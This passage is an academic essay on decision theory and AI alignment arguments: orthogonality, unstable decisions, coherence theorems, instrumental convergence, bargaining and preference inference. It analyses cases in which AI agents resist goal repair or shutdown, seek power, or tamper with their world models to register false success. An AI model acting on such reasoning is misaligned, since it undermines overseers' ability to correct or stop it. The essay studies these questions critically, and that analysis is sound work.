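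Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become intelligent. But designers could build an intelligent system first and give it this goal afterwards. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains that an agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goal. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, would consider which goal leads to more paperclips. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants a lasting decline in its efficiency has no reason to give up that goal, and it has a reason to stop anyone from repairing it later. It might even stay intelligent for some time, because it may need its intelligence to prevent the repair.

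The goal "Do what nobody predicts you will do" doesn't mention intelligence, so Armstrong's exception for self-reference doesn't cover it. His exception for complexity might, if the agent had to check every possible predictor before acting. Otherwise, whether the agent can succeed depends on who is predicting. Like Scriven's chooser, an agent with only two options can't prove both forecasters wrong if they disagree, though a third option would let it do so.

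If the forecasters announce their predictions, the agent can act against any prediction it hears, a policy described in *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016). This takes very little intelligence, as Contrarian showed. But the goal becomes contradictory if "nobody" includes the agent. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) points out that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. An agent that knows what it is about to do has therefore already failed.

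Tossing a coin at the last moment would stop the agent from knowing its choice in advance, but then the goal has to define what counts as a prediction. If lucky guesses count, someone guessing between two options will be right half the time. If only well-founded, confident forecasts count, tossing a coin that nobody can foresee always achieves the goal.

These readings fit the limited conclusion of Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. Self-referential contradictions are one of four challenges the paper examines to the orthogonality thesis and to a companion claim, that agents with very different final goals would adopt similar intermediate ones, such as survival. Häggström found that the challenges raise doubts about how widely the two claims apply but are "far from conclusive". A podcast from the same year, *Häggström on AI motivations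 and risk* (2019), treats self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems. The distinction is useful here because "Be less intelligent than you are today" is self-referential but coherent, and becomes incoherent if the word "today" is removed. The goal about predictions is incoherent only if the agent counts as one of the predictors.

### Goals that an agent has reason to replace

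In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in any environment, and the weak version is that each combination is possible in some environment. Their exceptions depend on the agent's surroundings and count only against the strong version. In one, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you value unless you start valuing something else.

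Häggström's 2021 paper describes a similar case, in which an AI's only goal is paperclips. A more powerful AI can read its code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the weaker AI rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat works if the weaker AI follows causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not if it follows FDT, which was partly designed to resist blackmail. Whether an agent can keep a goal may therefore depend on its decision theory as well as its intelligence.

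The goal of being unpredictable could become an exception of this kind. If a forecaster predicts the agent by reading its goal, the agent might be harder to predict if it replaced that goal with one chosen at random that the forecaster couldn't foresee or read. In that case, the goal would give the agent a reason to abandon it. The goal of being less intelligent gives no such reason, since the agent can pursue it without deceiving or influencing anyone.

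### Does modelling yourself make you an exception?

Some critics would widen Armstrong's exception to cover any agent that models itself. They argue that an AI acting on the physical world is part of it, so an accurate world model has to include the AI and its reasoning. The AI then has to optimize both the state of the world and the accuracy of its model, and these can conflict. A planner that can alter the model could make it register success without achieving anything. A model trained only to predict accurately could steer the planner towards making its predictions come true. On this view, designers have to include "don't break the world model" in the goal, so a powerful AI can't have just any goal. A chess program avoids the problem because its world is only a board.

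One objection is that an accurate model is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to protect its model even without a separate goal of doing so. Another is that the argument doesn't distinguish between wanting more paperclips and wanting a high reading on a paperclip counter. Tampering with the counter achieves only the second goal. An AI that wants paperclips and judges plans with its current model can foresee that tampering will produce few of them, so it will reject that plan. A third objection is that the orthogonality thesis requires only that some intelligent agent could have a given goal, so designs that break don't refute it.

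An agent could also build a separate, more powerful optimizer to pursue its goal. Defenders of the wider exception reply that if the optimizer serves the agent's wishes, the optimizer's goal refers to the agent, whose plans refer back to the optimizer, so the circularity remains. That is true, but circularity isn't necessarily a contradiction. For example, two FairBots reason about each other and still cooperate.

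The objections succeed for ordinary goals such as making paperclips, but the first fails for "be less intelligent than you are". An accurate model is part of what makes an agent intelligent, so an agent with this goal has a reason to damage its model and can't treat it only as a tool to protect. Armstrong's narrower exception therefore fits this case. "Do what nobody predicts you will do" also requires a circular model, since the agent has to model people who are modelling it. But so does winning at matching pennies, which is a coherent goal.

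### What a specification can add

If a goal is coherent but the situation is unstable, a designer can add to the goal. Entries marked "inference" in the table follow from results about these problems, not from anyone's proposal.

| Addition | What it settles | What it leaves open | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score whole policies, and let predictions change with the policy | Death in Damascus (sometimes with a tie), the Adversarial Offer | Matching pennies, the minority game, naming numbers | Yudkowsky and Soares; Bell and colleagues for learners |
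| Permit and supply private randomness | Matching pennies, and Death in Damascus if Death can't foresee the coin | Naming numbers, and coordination in the minority game | Von Neumann and Nash; Foster for language models |
| State what predictors may know | Whether a coin helps in Damascus, and whether anyone can predict Contrarian | The minority game, naming numbers | Inference |
| Add a rule for ties | Ordinary ties | Unstable cases in which others can foresee the rule | Inference |
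| Fall back on the best guaranteed minimum | Matching pennies, the Adversarial Offer | Death in Damascus, the minority game, naming numbers | Von Neumann for zero-sum games; otherwise inference |
| Set a good-enough threshold | Naming numbers if utility is bounded, and some versions of Death in Damascus | Wald's game, an infallible Death | Philosophers cited by Tucker for naming numbers; otherwise inference |
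| Put a bound on utility | Ivan's bets | All seven cases, unless combined with another addition | *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* |

Scoring policies isn't enough if the agent still treats the prediction as fixed. Neal shows that Newcomb insurance stays unstable when CDT compares whole strategies instead of single acts. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have proposed that a decision rule should use only quantities to which the agent has "stable access". An agent has stable access to a quantity if it can identify an option that maximizes the quantity, and can still do so supposing it will take that option. The causal expected utility of strategies fails this test in Newcomb insurance, so the test detects the instability, but it doesn't determine what the agent should choose.

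Letting the prediction change with the policy gives an answer. If you plan to bet that the predictor was wrong, a policy of taking one box earns more on average than a policy of taking two, so you should take one. This is less useful in matching pennies, where a policy has no score until someone specifies how the opponent will respond to it.

Private randomness also helps when agents learn models of one another. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) defines an equilibrium in which each agent's model is the best available predictor of what happens when all the agents act on their models. Such an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if agents can randomize over their models' parameters. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as Nash's did.

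Allowing an agent to randomize doesn't help if it prefers not to. Expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom, which implies that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Agents that violate the axiom may value a mixture at less than the average value of its parts, and so avoid mixing. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated a game designed to show this, and every pairing that included such agents ended in pure strategies. But so did a pairing of two ordinary learners, perhaps because of noise in their learning, so the simulation is only weak evidence that violating the axiom caused the result.

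An agent can also undervalue the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, a CDT agent who has finished deliberating about Damascus, being offered a truly random coin for $1. The coin would give him a 50 per cent chance of escaping Death, who would otherwise foresee his choice. But Carl evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of his choice, so he expects at least a 50 per cent chance of escaping without the coin and has no reason to pay for it. A designer who wants Carl to use the coin must either tell him to use it or change how he evaluates his options.

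A goal should state whether predictors can read the agent's code, foresee its random numbers and finish their calculations before it acts. Each of these abilities changed the answer to an earlier problem. But writing an assumption into a goal doesn't make it true. An agent designed to assume that nobody can predict its coin tosses will keep tossing the coin even when a predictor can foresee the result.

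**A rule for ties** can undo a mixed equilibrium. The moves a player mixes between have equal expected value, so a rule such as "if tied, show heads" would apply every time, and an opponent who knew the rule would always win. In the minority game, a fixed rule like this would send every copy to the same side.

Deliberation in Damascus ends in a tie too. Khan proved that a model of deliberation that reconciles causal and evidential decision theory in Newcomb problems gives no resolute answer in unstable problems. The proof assumes a plausible account of the "tickle", the inclination an agent notices in itself before choosing. If the man breaks the tie by picking the city that comes first in the alphabet, Death can predict this and wait in Aleppo. The tie-breaking rule therefore has to be random, and Death must be unable to foresee the result.

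**Maximizing the guaranteed minimum** works well when there is a safe option. In the Adversarial Offer, buying nothing guarantees that the buyer loses nothing. In the Frustrater, the envelope guarantees $40. Tossing a coin that nobody can predict to choose between the two boxes guarantees an average of $50, because the boxes always hold $100 in total. The best fallback therefore depends on what predictors may know. In Dionysos's version of Damascus, however, the worst result in Homs is −20 and the worst in either other city is −25, so this rule selects Homs, which almost everyone wants to avoid. In the minority game every choice can lose, and in the number game there is always a larger guarantee.

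**A good-enough threshold** can stop an agent from switching back and forth. Suppose Death predicts outright choices with 60 per cent accuracy, and the man's goal requires only a 40 per cent chance of survival. He will still believe the other city is safer, but his goal no longer gives him a reason to change his mind. If Death is infallible, he cannot meet any threshold above zero. If the threshold is zero, remaining undecided is acceptable too, even when Death foresees the results of indecision perfectly.

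Learners can also aim for a response that is only nearly the best. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions and for any chosen margin, every agent's play eventually comes within that margin of a best response to the others' play and stays there in every later round. Nachbar's theorem suggests that such assumptions become hard to satisfy if the agents consider a wide and varied range of opponents.

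**A bound on utility** by itself does little more than block bets like Ivan's. If the goal also includes a threshold, the player knows when to stop naming larger numbers. But a designer who adds a bound only to guarantee an answer may also change which gambles the agent accepts in ordinary decisions.

### "Win as often as possible"

Suppose a designer gives an AI system the goal "win as often as possible". If "often" means the share of rounds won, the maximum is 100 per cent. If it means the total number of wins and play never ends, a player who wins one round in a hundred and a player who wins half both win infinitely many rounds, so the total can't rank one above the other. The goal should therefore refer to the long-run share.

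In matching pennies, the goal must also state how the system should treat its opponent. Suppose the system plays Row, and Column has shown heads 60 per cent of the time. Always showing heads wins 60 per cent of rounds if Column keeps doing so, but none if Column notices and adapts. Tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds in either case, if Column can't foresee the toss. The goal could reasonably mean maximising the win rate the system expects from the evidence or maximising the win rate it can guarantee, and these lead to different moves. Under the second reading, the goal has a definite answer if the system has a private source of random numbers.

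In Damascus, winning means surviving. The table shows the man's chance of survival under different assumptions about Death.

| What Death foresees | Chance if he picks a city | Chance if he tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Every outright choice, but no coin toss | 0% | 50% |
| Every outright choice and every toss | 0% | 0% |
| 60 per cent of outright choices and every toss | 40% | 0% |

If the goal scores whole policies and specifies what Death can foresee, the system can read the answer from the table. It tosses the coin in the first row and picks a city in the third. In the second row, all policies tie because nothing can save the man, so any tie-breaking rule will do. If the goal doesn't specify what Death can foresee, the system can't tell whether tossing the coin will save the man or kill him.

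In a minority game between three copies of the system, the goal has to specify whose wins count. If each copy tries to maximize its own wins and tosses a fair coin, each wins a quarter of the time. Counting all the copies' wins together doesn't raise that rate, because if every copy chooses side A with probability *p*, the average number of winners is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.75. To do better, the copies need something that distinguishes them.

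A mediator could coordinate the copies. *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists communication equilibrium, in which players can send messages to a mediator before they act, among the standard extensions of Nash equilibrium. With three copies, the mediator could choose one at random to be alone, then tell each copy which side to take. The result is always one of the game's pure equilibria, so no copy can gain by disobeying if the other two obey. One copy wins every round, and each wins a third of the time.

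If all three copies work for the same person, the mediator isn't necessary. The designer can number the copies and tell copy 1 to choose A and the other two to choose B. Copy 1 wins every round and the others never do, which is fine if only the total matters. If the copies work for three different people, two of them have a reason to object, and the goal has to include a rota or a random draw that all three accept.

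## Rationality assumptions in arguments about AI alignment

A designer who knows the situation can add the missing assumption to a goal. People trying to predict how advanced AI systems will behave often know neither the goal nor the situation, so they rely on general claims about rational agents. Some of these claims fail or need restricting when others respond to an agent's choice.

### Will capable agents maximize expected utility?

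In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She now has a mushroom slice again and one penny less. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another strategy was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

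Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that AI safety researchers have built on such examples:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such systems as maximizing expected utility.

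Thornley thinks premise 1 is false. The best-known theorem of this kind, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
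- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix each with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity from the start.

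Completeness is the weak assumption in these arguments. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make you prefer it. You aren't indifferent, because if you were, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. A trader might get you to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Thornley points out that you can avoid this loss by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down, even though your preferences are still incomplete and no utility function represents them. This policy requires memory, so a forgetful agent like the striker in the penalty shoot-out could still lose the dollar.

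Defenders of coherence arguments have replied with weaker claims. Yudkowsky's version is a loose family of results, each linking one kind of self-defeating behaviour to one kind of inconsistency. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth and David Lorell, 2024) assumes a world without chance and an agent that cares only about the state of the world at a final time. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) treats coherence as a pressure on agents rather than something a theorem guarantees.

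The conclusion also requires a limit on what the utility function can be about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour maximizes a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even the diner's trades are coherent if she values making exactly those trades.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still offers coherence theorems as one reason to expect utility maximizers. However, it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback and presents a rival view of agents as active predictors. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models and fits utilities to them, counting preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive. Its test for expected utility compares the value a model assigns to a lottery with the average value of the outcomes.

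An agent that satisfies all four axioms for ranking lotteries may still have no settled choice. The man in Damascus satisfies them if he ranks lotteries purely by his chance of survival. That ranking never changes, but the lottery each city offers does, because he revises his view of where Death is waiting as he makes up his mind. The axioms constrain only the ranking, so they don't determine where he goes.

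An agent that maximizes expected utility can still follow a dominated strategy. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer maximizes expected utility at each step, as CDT calculates it, and still pays 20 cents to cancel a sale that he could have declined for nothing. An advanced agent might follow FDT and decline both offers, but the coherence argument gives no reason to expect this, since CDT and FDT agents both maximize expected utility and differ only in how they calculate it.

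The argument therefore holds only if the agent's preferences are complete and the odds attached to its options do not depend on what it expects to choose. Even then, the pressure towards coherence may be weak. Bostrom observes that agents who expect to meet no clever bookmakers, or who refuse all bets, lose little by having some incoherent beliefs.

### What a goal predicts

If we know what an agent wants, we can often guess what it will do. Bostrom argues that we can sometimes do so even without knowing its final goal, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims that people combine when they argue from this idea to catastrophe. With the step between them made explicit, the argument is:

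1. Some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Intelligent agents tend to pursue whatever raises that chance.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue those things.
4. They will pursue them far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still relied on this reasoning in December 2025 to defend the claim that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

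In matching pennies, you may know exactly what Row wants and that she is highly intelligent, yet have no idea whether she will show heads. An outcome can still be easier to predict than a move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. You predict each move of both programs equally well, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because the move is probably better than you realized, whereas such a move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner.

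In matching pennies, we can't predict the outcome from Row's intelligence either, because however intelligent she is, she can't expect to win more than half the rounds against a fair coin. Her intelligence does help us predict how she will prepare. She will want a coin that Column can't foresee, and she will pay to find out how Column's coin will land. Similarly, the man in Damascus would bribe the keeper of Death's appointment book if he could, whichever city he ended up in. Bostrom made the same distinction, writing that we can predict that an agent will pursue useful intermediate goals but not which specific actions it will take.

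Other agents' reactions can also reverse a tendency. Bostrom lists information among the things useful for most goals. In standard models it never has negative value, but he notes that these models assume other agents can't see into the agent's mind. If they can, an agent may do better by knowing or thinking less, as with the agent that keeps its reasoning simple so that Newcomb's predictor can follow it. Bostrom adds that the possible presence of rival superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

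Thorstad's objections don't depend on other agents. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Premise 2 leaves out these competing goals. Claim 4 is stronger still, since many agents want some power but very few want total control of humanity.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. As a simple example, an agent might have to end up either shut down or in one of two corners of a room. If three different rewards are randomly assigned to these three states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a third of the possible assignments, so the agent prefers the room in the other two-thirds. Their theorem generalizes this result, showing that an agent does better by keeping more options open under most ways of assigning a given set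 of rewards to states.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. The result may also be easy to get around. A designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffled rewards would then favour Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them equally, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do about shutdown. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them, an objection that Thorstad (2024) develops in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

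The best reply is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), which defends a modest version of the claim that they will. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to prefer a larger range, on several definitions of "larger". But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has two options that can't be ranked. One lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half and leaves the rest at a sixth each.

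| | Rule one outcome out | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which option offers more useful power without knowing whether the agent is easy or hard to please. This matters less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the tendency to seek power is much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life.

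Tarsney's model gives every chance event a fixed probability, so it doesn't cover predictors who respond to what the agent is likely to do. It also assumes an expected utility maximizer, although Tarsney doubts the coherence arguments for expecting one. Goal preservation may also have to come off the proposed list of convergent goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

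Unstable decisions therefore have little effect on an agent's broad tendency to seek power when nobody responds to its plans. When others do respond, the argument for this tendency must be limited to preparations that help the agent whatever they do. The argument cannot predict particular moves. Thorstad's doubts about claim 4 apply in every case.

### Will advanced agents reason alike?

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid costly conflict because they will all find the same correct way to make decisions. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, examines a common proposal for bargaining, which is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. One way to show that this would prevent conflict is:

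1. Nearly all agents capable enough for high-stakes bargaining will converge on the same decision procedure.
2. Each will therefore reason that if it makes a fair demand, the other will too.
3. So they will make fair demands and reach agreement.

Nate Soares makes a related argument about trade. Suppose a market will offer Alice and Bob one of two deals, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. They can't trade with each other. Soares argues that followers of logical decision theory will accept whichever deal comes, because both do well on average if both reason this way. DiGiovanni replies that agents who follow causal decision theory could commit to the same policy in advance. If Bob hasn't committed before the deal arrives, Soares needs a separate reason to think that Alice's decision depends on Bob's.

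Sharing a decision theory doesn't supply that reason, because two agents can follow the same theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts in their calculations. We also can't assume that the most effective procedure will prevail, because what works in bargaining depends on the other party. For every agent there is some problem on which another agent does better, so "most effective" means little unless we specify the opponents an agent will meet.

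A game called Chicken shows what can go wrong. Each of two agents insists on its demand or yields.

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Insist | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure the other will yield expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from insisting and 1.9 from yielding, so it insists. If both agents start with that belief, both insist and each loses 10, though neither has miscalculated. If each knew that the other would make the same choice, both would yield and get 2, but the argument has to establish that they would know this.

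Waiting to see what the other agent does doesn't solve the problem, because it lets the other agent commit first. DiGiovanni distinguishes this kind of bargaining from problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would gladly move to mutual cooperation and need only a way to rely on each other. Programs such as FairBot provide a way to do this, and even agents who follow causal decision theory can use them. In bargaining, the agents want different agreements, and becoming more capable doesn't by itself remove that conflict.

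Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side, then offers a series of outcomes that are worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each step lowers the agent's own payoff more than the other's, so neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part. If it expects the other side to back down anyway, it may worry that a procedure that makes conflict less damaging will encourage the other side to ask for more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

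The strongest replies to DiGiovanni drop the idea that agents reason alike. One commenter pointed out that an agent might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent will reject a greedy demand, or might know from experience that most agents accept only fair ones. DiGiovanni agrees that both possibilities are important, but an agent that commits to a greedy demand first can hope that others will read its code and give in. The same commenter suggested leaving such problems to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni answers that early systems may have to make commitments before they are good at this, or may inherit bad commitments from people.

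DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to how confident these arguments make people. There is also no clear pressure towards the decision theories that the arguments favour. Bell and colleagues' results suggest pressure in the opposite direction, since learners that keep exploring can settle only on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

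Copies of current AI systems tend to reason alike. In the 2026 tests by Ballestero and colleagues, this helped them match each other's answers but not choose different ones. In Chicken, one player gains by insisting while the other yields, and the players can't work out who should do which from similar reasoning alone. The convergence argument therefore fails as a general reason to expect agreement, though it can work for copies that know they are copies, in games where the same choice suits them all.

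### Reading preferences from play

Many plans for aligning AI depend on learning what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for rewards that would make someone's observed behaviour a good choice. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine learns it through their interactions. Stuart Russell made this approach central to the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In outline, the argument is:

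1. People's choices are at least roughly the best ones available, given their preferences.
2. A machine can observe those choices and the situations in which people make them.
3. So it can work out the preferences and act on them.

The lopsided version of matching pennies is a counterexample to the step from 1 and 2 to 3. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time regardless of *k*, her prize for matching on Top. A machine that watched her play a million rounds could not tell whether the prize is 2 or 8, even though she always plays a best response.

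If Row's prize is *k*, Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*. If Column plays Left one time in eight, and the machine knows all the other payoffs, it can infer that *k* is 8. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. A player must be indifferent between the actions she mixes, so her opponent's frequencies constrain her payoffs.

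If the machine knows none of Row's payoffs, it learns much less. When Column plays Left one time in eight, Row is indifferent only if her choice matters seven times as much against Left as against Right. This is true of her actual payoffs, where choosing Top gains her 7 against Left and loses her 1 against Right. It remains true if we reverse the sign of every payoff, so the same play is an equilibrium whether Row wants to match or to avoid matching. Barbara and colleagues note that payoffs of zero everywhere also fit any equilibrium.

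Some work on inferring payoffs from observed play tries to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the play, so that users of the estimates can choose among them later. Even this can be impossible. If a player always chooses B over A, then B must be at least as good as A, but if she chooses A even once in a billion rounds, the two must be exactly equal. No realistic amount of data can separate these cases, yet they allow very different payoffs. The set becomes learnable if every action that players use has some minimum probability, or if the players need only be close to equilibrium.

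In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 per cent of the people playing Row chose Top, so real people aren't in equilibrium here. A machine that assumed exact equilibrium, and saw Column using both actions, would wrongly infer that Column's choice matters 24 times as much when Row plays Bottom as when she plays Top, because otherwise Column wouldn't be willing to mix against such a Row. It would explain Row's attraction to a large prize by attributing a strange preference to Column.

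A model that allows for mistakes can make it possible to infer more about players' payoffs from their play. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, so Row's own prize affects how often she plays Top. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) derives an exact condition under which such play determines the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game, assuming the payoffs depend linearly on unknown parameters.

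Inferring players' rewards from their behaviour requires knowing how prone to error they are. In the standard model, the logarithm of Row's odds of playing Top equals her precision λ times the advantage of Top over Bottom. In the lopsided game, that advantage is *kq* − 1 when Column plays Left with probability *q*. Suppose Row plays Top 88 per cent of the time, so the logarithm is about 2, and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. Then *k* must be about 12 if λ is 1, but about 8 if λ is 2. Because the same behaviour fits either a careless player with a large prize or a careful player with a smaller one, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to estimate rewards and the degree of rationality together.

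Watching Row face opponents who behave in different ways would help separate these explanations. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) calculate how much variation is needed when today's choices also affect tomorrow's situation, as when an airline decides whether to enter a route. In the simplest case, with two situations and two actions for each side, an observer with no prior restrictions on the payoffs must see at least three different patterns of behaviour by the rival, and also two different sets of rules for how actions change the situation. Extra variation of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other.

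Meeting these minimums may not be enough in practice. If the rival enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three markets, the payoffs are identifiable in principle, but measuring them would take an enormous amount of data. Cutting the variation in the rival's behaviour to a tenth raises the data needed about a hundredfold, or ten thousandfold if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly. On US air routes where both American and Southwest appear, Liu and Lin found Southwest active in 95.4 per cent of the quarterly observations. Even the rival effect they could measure best had a range of uncertainty almost six times as wide as the variation in observed behaviour. Narrowing it to match would take about 35 times as much information.

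Incomplete preferences cause a different error. Someone who can't rank the egg and the album may choose the egg over the album today, and the album over the egg plus a dollar tomorrow. A machine that assumes complete preferences has to treat one of these choices as a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about assistance games, where forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. It also criticizes the preference data that developers use to align current systems, because people who compare two answers generally can't reply that neither is better.

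Defenders of assistance games can answer that Row is a bad model of the person in them. Row gains by being unpredictable, whereas a person with a helpful machine gains by being understood, so she has a reason to make her choices informative. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that we can still view an early form of assistance game as inferring payoffs from a Nash equilibrium, but in that game the machine can also act and ask questions. The defenders' answer is a good one for what the person does with the machine, but it doesn't cover records of how she bids, negotiates or competes with other people, where she may have good reason to hide what she wants.

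The argument must be limited to choices that vary with the preferences the machine is trying to learn. Choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the odds of rain are known meets that condition. Equilibrium play in a contest may not, unless the machine also observes variation in the opponents' behaviour and has a tested model of the players' mistakes.
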